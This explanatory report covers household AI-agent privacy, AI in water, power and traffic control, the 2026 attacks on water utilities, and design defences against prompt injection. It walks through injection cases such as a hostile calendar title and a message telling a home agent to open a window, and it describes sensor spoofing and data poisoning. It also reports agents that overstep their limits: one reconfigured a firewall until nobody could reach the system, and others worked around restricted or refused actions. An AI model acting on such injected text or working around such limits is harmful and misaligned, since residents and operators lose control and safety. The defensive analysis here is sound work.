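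An agent could find it harder to judge who may know what in a home than in an office. Offices have job titles and written policies that help settle this, while families rely on unspoken understandings that can change after an argument or in the week before a birthday. But relatives already know a great deal about one another, so many disclosures would tell them nothing new.

People who share a home may want different things from its agent. In *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025), for example, a child and a neurodivergent resident want different lighting. An assistant can look for a compromise on brightness, but not on whether to tell a parent where a teenager went. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that training a model to serve one user gives it no rule for settling such conflicts. The model may instead favour whoever words a request most assertively, which in a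 home could give more power to the person who already dominates.

None of these benchmarks includes a household member who uses the assistant to monitor another, for example by asking who visited or when someone left the house. PrivacyBench would not count the assistant's answer as a leak, because it checks only what the agent sends to other people or changes in the user's applications. An assistant could therefore score well on PrivacyBench and still be effective for surveillance within a family.

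*Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) examined major brands' English-language privacy policies. If the policies mentioned bystanders at all, it was usually in obscure disclaimers that made the device owner responsible. The policies gave owners almost no warnings or practical means of meeting that responsibility, so guests depend on hosts who may not know they are responsible.

### Do people differ too much for a model to apply norms?

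One objection to contextual integrity is that there is no single set of household norms for a model to apply. People disagree, for example, about whether a partner should hear their emails read aloud. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) tested this objection with survey answers from 500 people. The survey asked whether a smart-home assistant's provider could pass various kinds of data to partners, housemates, visitors, neighbours and companies.

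The researchers used 60 of each person's answers as a record of past decisions and asked models to predict another ten. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of a person's approvals that the model found with the share of its predicted approvals that were right. For approved disclosures, GPT-5 scored 27% using general norms it had learned in training, 58% with a list of norms drawn from the survey, and 79% with the person's past answers. The objection therefore holds for general norms, but individuals are consistent enough for a model to learn from their choices.

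Flemings and colleagues' method, ARIEL, looks for a past decision that differs from the new request in only one parameter. A language model ranks the two values, for example by how much the user trusts each recipient, and fixed rules use the ranking to determine whether the past decision applies to the new request. If the user let a housemate hear a calendar entry and trusts a partner more, ARIEL approves telling the partner. If the user refused to tell a close friend, it also refuses to tell a less trusted neighbour. When no past decision settles the request, or the relevant ones are evenly split, ARIEL asks the user.

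ARIEL raised GPT-5's score to 87% but left 24% of the requests for the user to decide. On the requests ARIEL did decide, just showing GPT-5 the past answers scored 86%, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro the two methods scored almost the same. ARIEL's main advantage on the smart-home data is identifying which requests to leave to the user.

PrivacyFlow consulted the user on 3.1% of tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash but on 89.4% with GPT-5.4, and there would be little point in having an agent that asks that often. The user in that experiment was another language model, which accepted most proposals, as a tired person might.

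Past choices are also a limited guide, because new users have none and people contradict themselves. One respondent refused to share bank details for making transactions, then accepted the same disclosure with no purpose given. More importantly for a household, the smart-home survey covered only people's own data. ARIEL could learn that the tenant is willing to tell the flatmate about the epilepsy medicine. But if a video clip shows both the tenant and the visiting friend, their past choices might conflict, and ARIEL has no rule for deciding between two people.

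## What changes when AI is connected to water, power and traffic systems?

When a utility or city connects AI to its water, power or traffic systems, a wrong output can flood a street or cut the pressure in a water main, as well as expose data. Operators are building AI into their monitoring and control, though most research on AI agents that run infrastructure still takes place in simulation. Attackers also use AI to write tools for breaking into industrial equipment, which US agencies describe as an active threat.

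### Why secrecy often comes second

Operational technology (OT) includes more than power stations and treatment works. The definition in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) also covers building management, fire control and door access systems, so a large block of flats may contain some. (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.)

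Much of this equipment relies on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small, rugged computers that read sensors, run a stored program and set outputs many times a second. At a water tower, the program might start a pump when the level falls below two metres and stop it at four. Such a PLC follows fixed rules and is not an AI agent. Supervisory software, known as SCADA, collects readings from many controllers and lets staff view them and change settings on screen.

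Someone who copies a water tower's readings doesn't interrupt the supply, but someone who stops the pump cuts pressure to homes, and someone who removes the upper limit makes the tower overflow. Safety and availability therefore often matter more than secrecy in operational technology (OT), and some ordinary office security measures can be dangerous there. For example, locking users out after several wrong passwords protects an email account, but it could keep an operator from closing a valve in an emergency.

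Operators of these systems still need to keep some data secret. CISA asks them to protect network and logic diagrams, which stay useful to an attacker for years. It also warns that short-lived readings such as voltage or pressure can reveal patterns of activity, and that a model trained on these readings may retain them longer than the operator intended.

OT is also hard to test and upgrade. Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that unexpected network traffic can disrupt industrial equipment, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service. Many utilities lack staff and money, and cannot tolerate the disruption an upgrade might cause.

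### Attackers who use AI

In August 2026 five US agencies warned that attackers were actively targeting Siemens S7 controllers. According to NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers search the internet for poorly protected controllers and use AI to write scripts that they disguise as legitimate monitoring tools. They have mostly targeted manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

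The agencies think the attackers are probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* likewise describes reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks. But Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, told Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, that reconnaissance is the first half of a disruptive operation and that the second half takes little effort.

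NSA and its partner agencies say AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time an attacker needs, though they do not quantify the reduction. The weaknesses are old: known software flaws, default passwords and controllers that anyone can reach from the internet. The agencies mainly recommend familiar remedies, telling owners to list their controllers, take them off the internet, install patches, tighten access and watch for unusual activity. Some owners may not know their controllers are exposed, because a contractor set up the remote connection.

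Sabin reports that Frenos tested ten unnamed AI models and found that three could plan an attack on an industrial system in roughly 90% of attempts. Frenos sells security testing for such systems, and planning an attack is easier than carrying one out.

### The 2026 attacks on water systems

Attackers have already disrupted water supplies. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector in July. The attackers most often went through controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. Despite the headline, the figure counts systems rather than utilities, and a targeted system did not necessarily fail.

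CISA says the attackers who got in changed passwords to lock operators out and disconnected controllers from their networks. Some communities had to boil their water, and some utilities ran their plants by hand for a sustained period. FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) also lists flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. In Minnesota, the attackers hit more than 30 community systems. Officials had found no evidence that the attacks compromised drinking water safety, according to Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

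The evidence for AI-written scripts comes from the Siemens advisory. That evidence does not show that AI played a part in July's floods and boil-water notices, which exposed controllers alone could explain.

The two sets of incidents also differ in attribution. The Siemens advisory does not attribute the activity to anyone. Greig notes that US agencies had said in July that Iran-affiliated hackers were targeting several makes of controller, including Siemens, but a shared target does not show who wrote the scripts.

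Officials suspect Iran-backed hackers in the water intrusions, according to unnamed sources cited in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, also treats the Iranian link as a suspicion, while Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, calls the attacks Iranian without qualification. In late August, TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* still described the attribution as uncertain.

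On 30 November, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, made a more specific claim. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) reports that Unit 42 traced the targeting of US water utilities to CyberAv3ngers, an Iran-linked group that it says spent 18 months preparing ways to alter controllers from several manufacturers. This strengthens the case against the group but does not establish who caused each of the July disruptions.

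### Where operators may put AI

In December 2025, CISA published voluntary guidance on AI that operators themselves install. It wrote the guidance with Australia's cyber security centre (ACSC) and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance has four principles: understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in operational technology (OT), establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

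The agencies use the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial network into levels, to describe where AI typically sits.

| Level | What it contains | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep a safe state |
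| 2 | SCADA and operators' screens | Models that detect early signs of a fault and alert staff |
| 3 | Site-wide systems and archives of readings | Predicting maintenance and advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows or analyse exported data |

Narrow predictive models are therefore used close to the machinery, while language models are usually used for office work. This describes typical practice and is not a ban, and the list includes both existing and potential uses. An operator can still usefully start by asking why a language model would need to be any closer to the machinery.

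CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run a plant without it, or may misread its output. The agency suggests training staff to check that output against independent sources, such as a separate vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

CISA's firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because they can produce plausible but false information. An operator could still use one to summarise maintenance records, but a false summary can lead a person to make an unsafe decision, a risk that CISA also lists.

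CISA advises operators to ask, before adopting AI, whether an established technology would do the job. In its fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires that false alarms be rare. CISA also tells operators to ask vendors where their products contain AI, whether those products work without a constant internet connection, and how to turn the AI features off.

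CISA recommends that the plant send readings out to the AI system without giving the system a standing connection back into the control network. If the data continue to a business network, they should pass through a one-way link and a holding area that the operator audits.

Suppose a water company's agent reads both pump data and emails, and a malicious email hijacks it. If data can flow only from the pump to the agent, the attacker might obtain the readings or make the agent give bad advice, but could not use the agent's connection to reach the pump. The company gives up some automation in return, since a person or a conventional control system has to carry out whatever the agent recommends. An operator could also still follow bad advice.

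The operator should decide who is responsible for each part of the system, including the vendor's part. Testing should start on purpose-built test equipment, continue on realistic equipment that is not in service, and only then move to the live plant. The operator should set thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI system and returns to its older controls. CISA points out that current AI standards mostly concern office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires.

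**Oversight and failsafes.** People remain responsible for physical safety. CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. Operators can require a human check when a reading crosses a safety threshold or conflicts with a second sensor. They should also log the AI system's actions under its own identity, so investigators can distinguish them from the actions of staff and other machines.

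If the AI system fails, the plant should revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and the emergency plan should explain how to bypass the AI system. The FBI found that the damage from the water attacks depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation, and partly on whether the compromised controller ran equipment or only monitored it. However, manual operation requires trained people on site for as long as the fault lasts.

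Human oversight is probably the weakest of these safeguards. CISA warns that false alarms can distract operators and lead to further mistakes, and a tired operator may approve whatever appears on the screen. The guidance includes no measurements of how well people catch an AI system's errors.

### What agents do in research and in service

Researchers have built agents for all three kinds of infrastructure. Dong and colleagues describe one for each:

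- **Traffic.** LLMLight gives a language model live traffic conditions and lets it choose the next signal phase.
- **Power.** Grid-Agent plans a series of actions on the grid, and a second agent checks their stability and safety in an isolated test environment.
- **Water.** WaterAdmin's language model turns weather, human activity and staff instructions into operating targets, and a conventional optimiser then controls the pumps and valves.

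WaterAdmin comes closest to CISA's advice to keep language models away from machinery, although a badly chosen target could still drain a tank. LLMLight gives the model a more direct role. A city could limit the danger by keeping a conventional controller that prevents conflicting streams of traffic from getting a green light at the same time, whatever the model chooses. The model could still cause a traffic jam.

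Dong and colleagues find that most such studies cover a single system and rely on simulations, benchmark grids or offline data. They think agents are still far from being able to run real city systems safely over long periods. Their survey covers research rather than purchases, so it cannot show how many utilities already use agents or whether anyone has hijacked one. The 2026 water attacks do not answer these questions either, because the attackers reportedly got in through an exposed controller.

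### How a false reading could become a decision

An attacker can influence a city agent without hijacking it. *Sensor spoofing* makes a sensor report something false, while *data poisoning* corrupts the data from which a system learns or builds its picture of the world. Dong and colleagues warn that both can corrupt a city's digital twin, a virtual model of the city, and so bias the agent that relies on it. They did not carry out such an attack, but their blueprint for a future system shows how one could happen.

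A junction might divide 60 seconds of green time in proportion to the queues. With 10 cars waiting on the northern approach and 20 on the eastern, north should get 20 seconds and east 40. If an attacker makes the northern sensor report 40 cars, north gets 40 seconds and east gets 20.

1. **Update.** The twin records a queue of 40 on the northern approach.
2. **Retrieve.** The agent looks up the state of the junction and finds heavy congestion to the north.
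3. **Plan.** It proposes 40 seconds of green for north and 20 for east.
4. **Check.** It simulates the plan, and the plan appears to work, because the simulation starts from the same false queue.
5. **Act and observe.** The city applies the new timing. The longer queue now has half the green time it needs, while the northern sensor keeps reporting congestion, which seems to justify more of the same.

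The fourth step is the weak point. A check protects against a bad plan, but it cannot detect that the plan is based on false information unless it uses other evidence. CISA's advice about alternative sensors also applies here. For example, an overhead camera could show that the northern queue is short.

The attacker could fool a simple timing formula in the same way, so the agent does not create the weakness. But if the city also uses the twin to route buses or ambulances, one false queue could affect those decisions as well. Poisoned data could also cause errors after the sensor is repaired. In Dong and colleagues' blueprint, a city can use the outcomes it collects over time to improve its models, so months of false counts could train a model to predict congestion that does not occur.

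Filters for malicious instructions would not help against a wrong reading such as "40 cars", because it looks like any other reading and contains no instruction. A misleading sign, by contrast, contains text that the model follows as an instruction.

Attacks on controllers can also affect the AI that operators install, through false readings. According to ThreatRoundup, Unit 42 found that CyberAv3ngers had moved on to faking the values that operators see. An AI system that took its data from the same source would be misled along with the staff, so it could not serve as an independent check.

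### Agents that defend a city's network

Some researchers want to use agents to detect attacks. *Swarm-Driven Multi-Agent Reasoning for Smart City Security* (Jamshidi, Fung and colleagues, 2026) presents TPSC-Sec, a group of language-model agents that looks for attacks on a city's connected devices. It is meant to detect slow attacks in several stages, where no single event is suspicious enough to raise an alarm, such as a quiet scan of traffic sensors followed days later by an unusual login.

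Four agents each examine one kind of evidence: data traffic, the commands that devices exchange, the use of identities, and the order of events over time. A fifth combines their findings. Each agent proposes an explanation, such as "coordinated attack", and scores its confidence and the strength of its evidence. The system multiplies these scores, weights them by the agent's past reliability and adds up the support for each explanation. It then updates its belief in that explanation:

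New belief = (1 − *ρ*) × old belief + *η* × support − *μ* × contradiction

Here *ρ* sets how fast old beliefs fade, *η* sets the weight of new support, and *μ* sets the weight of disagreement. The idea comes from ant colonies, where a scent trail fades unless more ants follow it. Suppose two equally reliable agents suspect an attack, each with a confidence of 0.9 and evidence of 0.8. Each contributes 0.72, so total support is 1.44. The system accepts the leading explanation only if belief in it passes a threshold.

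Oddly, the formula counts an unsure agent's disagreement against an explanation more heavily than a confident agent's, because each agent that disagrees subtracts an amount proportional to one minus its own confidence. The confident agent does add more support to its own explanation, which partly makes up for this.

Across 500 runs, TPSC-Sec was right 94% of the time, compared with 88% for agents that took a simple majority vote and 84% for a single agent. Without the step that checks each agent's reasoning before the scores are combined, accuracy fell to 89%. Combining and checking the agents' opinions therefore seems to improve accuracy on this data.

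The data offer limited support for broader conclusions. Jamshidi and colleagues used ToN-IoT, a 2019 public benchmark from a university test laboratory. They acknowledge that they used only benchmark data and controlled scenarios, and that a live city would add delays and missing information. Both rival systems in the accuracy comparison were also built on language models, so the result does not show that TPSC-Sec detects attacks better than a conventional intrusion detector, which would be cheaper to run.

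A system with high benchmark accuracy can still raise many false alarms. Suppose one time window in 1,000 contains an attack, and the system correctly classifies 94% of the windows with attacks and 94% of those without. It would then raise about 60 false alarms for every real attack. CISA advises operators to compare a system's false alarms with the true rate of events before they rely on it.

TPSC-Sec took 8.4 seconds on average to reach a decision and 57 seconds at worst. That is fast enough to alert an analyst, but far too slow for the control cycle of a programmable logic controller (PLC).

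Besides raising alerts, the design selects a response to the threat it has identified. If a city let it disconnect suspicious devices, a false alarm could shut down a working pump and cause the kind of outage the design was meant to prevent. An attacker might provoke such an outage deliberately, because the agents read logs that can contain text from outsiders. Jamshidi and colleagues list attacks through such text as an unsolved problem.

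## How can an agent's design limit the harm from a malicious instruction?

An agent's design can limit the harm from a malicious instruction by restricting what the agent can do after reading one. Designers can give the agent fewer powers, separate the part that reads untrusted text from the part that acts, track where data came from, enforce fixed rules outside the model, have the agent ask the user before acting, and make actions reversible. None of these measures depends on recognising the malicious text. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found no single strategy that did well on all four of robustness, coverage, cost and scalability, so designers usually combine several.

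### Why filters are not enough

An input filter, such as the classifiers Google uses in Gemini, has to recognise an attack by its wording, which the attacker can change. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Developers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each command before adding the user's input, instead of trying to spot malicious input. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from information, so developers cannot apply the same fix inside a language model.

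Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of 12 published defences that worked on or inside the model. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original reports, but attackers who knew the defence and adapted to it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. In coding tests of Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

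Some harmful actions involve no malicious text. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent for a basic security check, and the agent changed the firewall and restarted services until nobody could reach the system. An input filter would not have flagged the request.

Filters still stop crude attacks cheaply, and their main cost to the user is false alarms.

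### Least privilege and separation

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies design principles that computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. One of them is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its present task needs. The paper's framework, AgentSandbox, would handle a restaurant booking like this:

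1. A *persistent agent*, which keeps the user's long-term profile and never deals with outsiders, receives the request.
2. A *data minimiser* passes on only what the booking needs, such as the time and the number of guests.
3. An *ephemeral agent*, a new model instance created for this task, contacts the restaurant's booking service.
4. An *I/O firewall* checks every message in and out against a fixed format and fixed rules.
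5. A *response filter* checks the result before the persistent agent receives it, and the system discards the ephemeral agent.

Least privilege prevents misuse of data and tools that the task does not require. If the ephemeral agent never receives the user's medical details, no instruction from the restaurant can extract them. But an agent that needs to send email can still send the wrong email. Someone also has to decide what each task needs, and if the limits are too strict, the agent cannot finish. AgentSandbox uses models to make this decision and automatically refines their instructions based on the results. This saves the user effort, but the limits depend partly on a model's judgement.

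Separation confines a hijacking to the ephemeral agent, so the malicious text disappears when the task ends. This protection fails if the text is included in the agent's result, as the malicious title was in the calendar attack on Gemini. A stricter design allows the reading agent to return only a yes or no, a number within a set range, or a choice from a list. A hijacked reading agent could still return a false answer, but not a new instruction. The user loses any information that doesn't fit one of these formats.

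Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSandbox on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, workplace messaging, travel and office work. The table shows their results averaged across the four areas.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Injection detector | 36.6% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| Delimiters around the user's request | 75.7% | 66.5% | 28.0% |
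| Repeating the user's request | 85.7% | 68.3% | 27.3% |
| Removing unneeded tools | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

The paper's text gives the attack success rate without defenses as 58.84%, but that figure is the share of tasks completed under attack. The correct average from its results is 44.4%. The paper also reports that AgentSandbox had the lowest attack success rate in every area, although the rate with the injection detector was 0% in banking and travel. The detector completed few tasks because it stopped the whole task whenever it suspected an attack.

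Removing unneeded tools, a simple form of least privilege, achieved most of the reduction in successful attacks by itself, but it lowered the agent's task completion rate by about 13 percentage points. AgentSandbox stopped more attacks than tool removal did and let the agent complete more tasks. However, Zhang and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. The main results come from one type of attack on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the attackers did not adapt to the defence.

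### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label over to anything derived from it. A typical label records how far the system trusts the data and who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the lower level of trust and keeps only the readers that both allow:

(readers A, trust A) + (readers B, trust B) = (readers in both A and B, lower of trust A and trust B)

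Suppose an assistant has a trusted shopping list that both the tenant and the flatmate may read, and an untrusted email that only the tenant may read. If the assistant combines them, the result is untrusted and only the tenant may read it. The assistant can show the result to the tenant, but cannot read it to the flatmate or use it to justify an action that requires trusted data.

This method can block attacks that contain no instruction, such as an invoice with the attacker's bank account number. It fails when the labels are wrong, for example if a user pastes a stranger's text into a trusted request. It also cannot correct a model that misunderstands trusted information.

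The main drawback is label creep, in which restrictive labels spread until the agent can do very little. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using invented tasks and no language model. Labels spread least when agents could communicate directly. When four of a task's 20 tool calls introduced sensitive data, routing messages through a central orchestrator raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points. Gemini's orchestrator has a similar central role. Limiting sensitive tools to a few agents helped, but no layout prevented the loss of usefulness, so systems also need safe ways to relax labels.

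*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) writes a complete plan before it reads any outside data, and rejects the plan if untrusted data would control a protected action. It also keeps trust labels on stored results, so an invoice saved on Monday is still untrusted when the user asks to pay it on Tuesday. On the AgentDojo benchmark, no attacks succeeded, but adding information-flow control reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version with several linked requests, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time and completed tasks fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Many of the rejected plans were legitimate, because some ordinary tasks depend on untrusted data, such as paying a bill using the information on it.

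The strongest 2026 result comes from *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026). When APPA blocks an action, it looks for a permitted way to continue. It can request approval for that one action, clean the data with an approved program, or read the untrusted material in a temporary branch that returns only answers in a preset form. No attacks succeeded in 1,320 test runs with three recent models. APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks on a public security benchmark and 87% to 91% on the researchers' own office workflows. Agents with permissive settings completed a similar share of the office tasks, but attacks on them succeeded 30.0% to 39.5% of the time.

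With one of the models, APPA completed 88% of the office tasks. This fell to 56.5% without temporary branches and to 35.0% without suggested ways to continue, while the attack success rate stayed at zero. Blocking alone was enough for security in these tests, but the agent needed the other features to be useful.

Even so, the 1,320 runs repeated only 44 task designs, and the guarantees depend on accurate labels and rules. APPA also completed fewer of the tasks involving stored memory than a rival defence with looser settings, which is a drawback for an assistant meant to remember things. Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo partly because leading models already resist its standard attacks without a defence. AgentSandbox's improvement over an undefended GPT-4o may therefore be a poor guide to how much it would help newer models.

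### Fixed rules outside the model

Ordinary code can check each tool call before it runs, whatever the model has decided. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a plan, which describes what an agent can do to complete a task, from a policy, which describes what it is allowed to do. In a home, a policy might cap the heating at 23°C and keep the windows closed when nobody is in. Google's ban on unlocking doors through Home MCP similarly restricts what an agent can do.

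A fixed rule blocks a forbidden action however persuasive the attacker's text is, and it also blocks the action when the model attempts it by mistake. It does not prevent harm that stays within the rules, such as heating an empty flat to 23°C for a week. Householders or manufacturers have to write the rules, and every rule will sometimes be wrong. For example, a rule against opening windows while nobody is home would stop a resident from clearing smoke before getting back.

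Rules for an agent's tool calls work best when they cover the action's details as well as the tool's name. For example, the same thermostat tool can set 19°C or 30°C. The defence in *LivePI* (2026) combines a filter on incoming text with separate rules for tool calls, which are based on more than the tool's name.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks each tool and its settings against rules. Its developers had reported that it cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo. In the new test, with a small open model, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with the defence in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. This last result is encouraging, but it comes from a single handmade attack on a weak model, and Narisetty and colleagues say it does not establish that such defences will resist determined attackers. They also compared seven designs and found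 that most handle harmful actions better than data leaks.

### Asking the user, and confirmation fatigue

Asking the user to confirm an action gives them a chance to stop it when every other measure has allowed it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

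| Method | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model approves some actions and asks about the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| User sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

People who had to approve each action still accepted about 40% of the actions they hadn't requested. Nearly nine in ten let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Excluding that call, the acceptance rate was 32%, and the accepted actions included some requests to read private messages or permanently delete a file.

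Setting rules in advance did not help, because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. These figures may not apply to a real attack, because participants supervised an agent through an imaginary day with nothing of their own at stake, and no attacker tried to mislead them.

When an agent asks for approval often, people can stop reading the prompts, which researchers call confirmation fatigue. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with files. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the action would do.

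Refusing an agent's requests can also be frustrating. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit. The paper suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse, so routine requests would carry lighter ones. Attackers may also manipulate the request for approval itself, as in the notification attack on Gemini.

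An agent can reduce approval fatigue by asking the user only when other checks cannot show whether an action is safe. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, a Microsoft agent that uses information-flow labels to decide when to ask. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole source. If a trusted colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action. With the model o3-mini, Prudentia needed up to 2.9 times fewer approvals than an agent that asked before every consequential action. The researchers assumed that users would approve safe requests and stop attacks, but a user who only skims a long email before vouching for it could approve a malicious line along with the rest.

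### Actions that can be undone

Making an agent's actions reversible can shorten the harm from an attack, although it does not block the attack. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own context, which software can always roll back, from changes in the outside world, which software can only sometimes reverse. For example, an assistant can switch off a light it turned on by mistake, but it cannot take back an email that someone has already read.

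*Parallax* (2026) proposes saving enough information before each destructive action to restore the previous state. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer included a way to reverse effects outside the agent.

Undoing an action also requires someone or something to notice it. The assistant could alert the resident to every window it opens, but the resident may ignore the extra messages. It would also have to keep a history of its actions, which can reveal when people were at home.

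### A message about a window

Suppose the tenant is at work and asks the assistant to read out the day's new messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to open the living-room window. The table covers each measure separately.

| Measure | Effect on the attack | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | May remove the instruction | The wording is unfamiliar |
| Least privilege | Withholds the window control, which reading messages does not require | The tenant's request also involves the windows |
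| Separation | Returns only the sender, topic and urgency | The reading agent can return free text |
| Data tracking | Blocks the action because an untrusted message led to it | The system wrongly trusts the sender |
| Fixed rule | Keeps windows closed while nobody is home | A sensor wrongly reports that someone is in |
| Confirmation | Lets the tenant refuse | The tenant approves without reading |
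| Reversal | Closes the window after an alert | A burglar is already inside |

Least privilege stops this attack first, because an agent that only reads messages cannot open a window. The attacker could instead tell the assistant to wait, as in the calendar attack. If the tenant later asks about the windows, the assistant will have the window control while the malicious message is still in the conversation. A new agent started for that request would not see the message. If the system keeps the same agent, data tracking or the fixed rule can still stop the attack.

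For a window, the fixed rule is probably the best final barrier because it applies however the instruction arrived. It would also block a genuine request from the flatmate to air the flat after painting, but the tenant could then open the window from the app, outside the agent's control. The few extra seconds this takes are a minor inconvenience compared with a burglary.

### Two agents built for homes

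*Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl, 2025) describes an agent that schedules a washing machine, a dishwasher and an electric car charger for when electricity is cheap. Three layers protect it:

- **Limits on requests** reject anything over 150 characters or 30 words, and allow at most 20 scheduling requests a minute.
- **Pattern matching** compares each request with more than 50 known forms of attack.
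- **Tagging** marks the user's words as untrusted and tells the model not to let them override its instructions.

El Makroum and colleagues report that these layers rejected malicious inputs the team had made up during development, but they give no success rates and leave testing by outside security experts to future work.

All three layers are meant to protect the model from its user. The agent also reads event titles and times from Google Calendar to work out when the car must be ready, and the paper describes no similar check on the titles. A malicious instruction in the title of an outsider's invitation could therefore bypass the limits on what the user types. The agent's narrow job is a better safeguard, because a hijacked agent could leave the car uncharged but could not open a window. The paper also calls for limits in the devices themselves, such as on battery capacity, that would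 apply whatever the model decides.

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) relies more on restricting access. The researchers connected agents to Home Assistant, an open-source home automation program, through tools they wrote. The agents could control devices and write automations, but had no access to the operating system or network settings. Each agent used a temporary access token that the user could revoke at any time. The test home combined simulated devices with real ones, such as a smart light, and excluded critical devices.

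When the researchers asked for restricted functions, the agent could not access them, but it tried to get the information through the tools it had. Designers therefore have to consider what permitted tools can do together. The researchers did not test hidden instructions or other injection attacks.

The design could also have been more restrictive. Home Assistant already offers a narrower interface for language models, but the researchers rejected it because it excluded administrative tasks. Revoking a token would also not stop the agent's automations.

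### Do strict limits defeat the purpose?

One objection to these measures is that people want an agent to deal with their messages, and an agent that cannot act on what it reads leaves that work to them. SPA, for example, completed barely half as many tasks with information-flow control as without it, and the over-cautious models in PromptShield-Home had the same problem in a more extreme form. Strong protection can also be expensive to run. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data, uses nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

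Kolluri and colleagues reply that such comparisons are unfair because they compare a protected agent that works alone with an unprotected one that may do anything. In practice, many agents ask for approval before each consequential action. With o3-mini, one such agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without help, compared with 59.1% for Prudentia. By this measure, strict limits made the agent more independent because it no longer had to ask about actions that the labels showed to be safe.

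The objection is strongest for tasks that depend on what an outsider has written. In a browser test where the agent only had to comment on a post or upvote it, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals, because it never had to read the untrusted text. Many household requests don't require reading untrusted text either. For example, an assistant can dim the lights when a resident asks without reading anyone's email.

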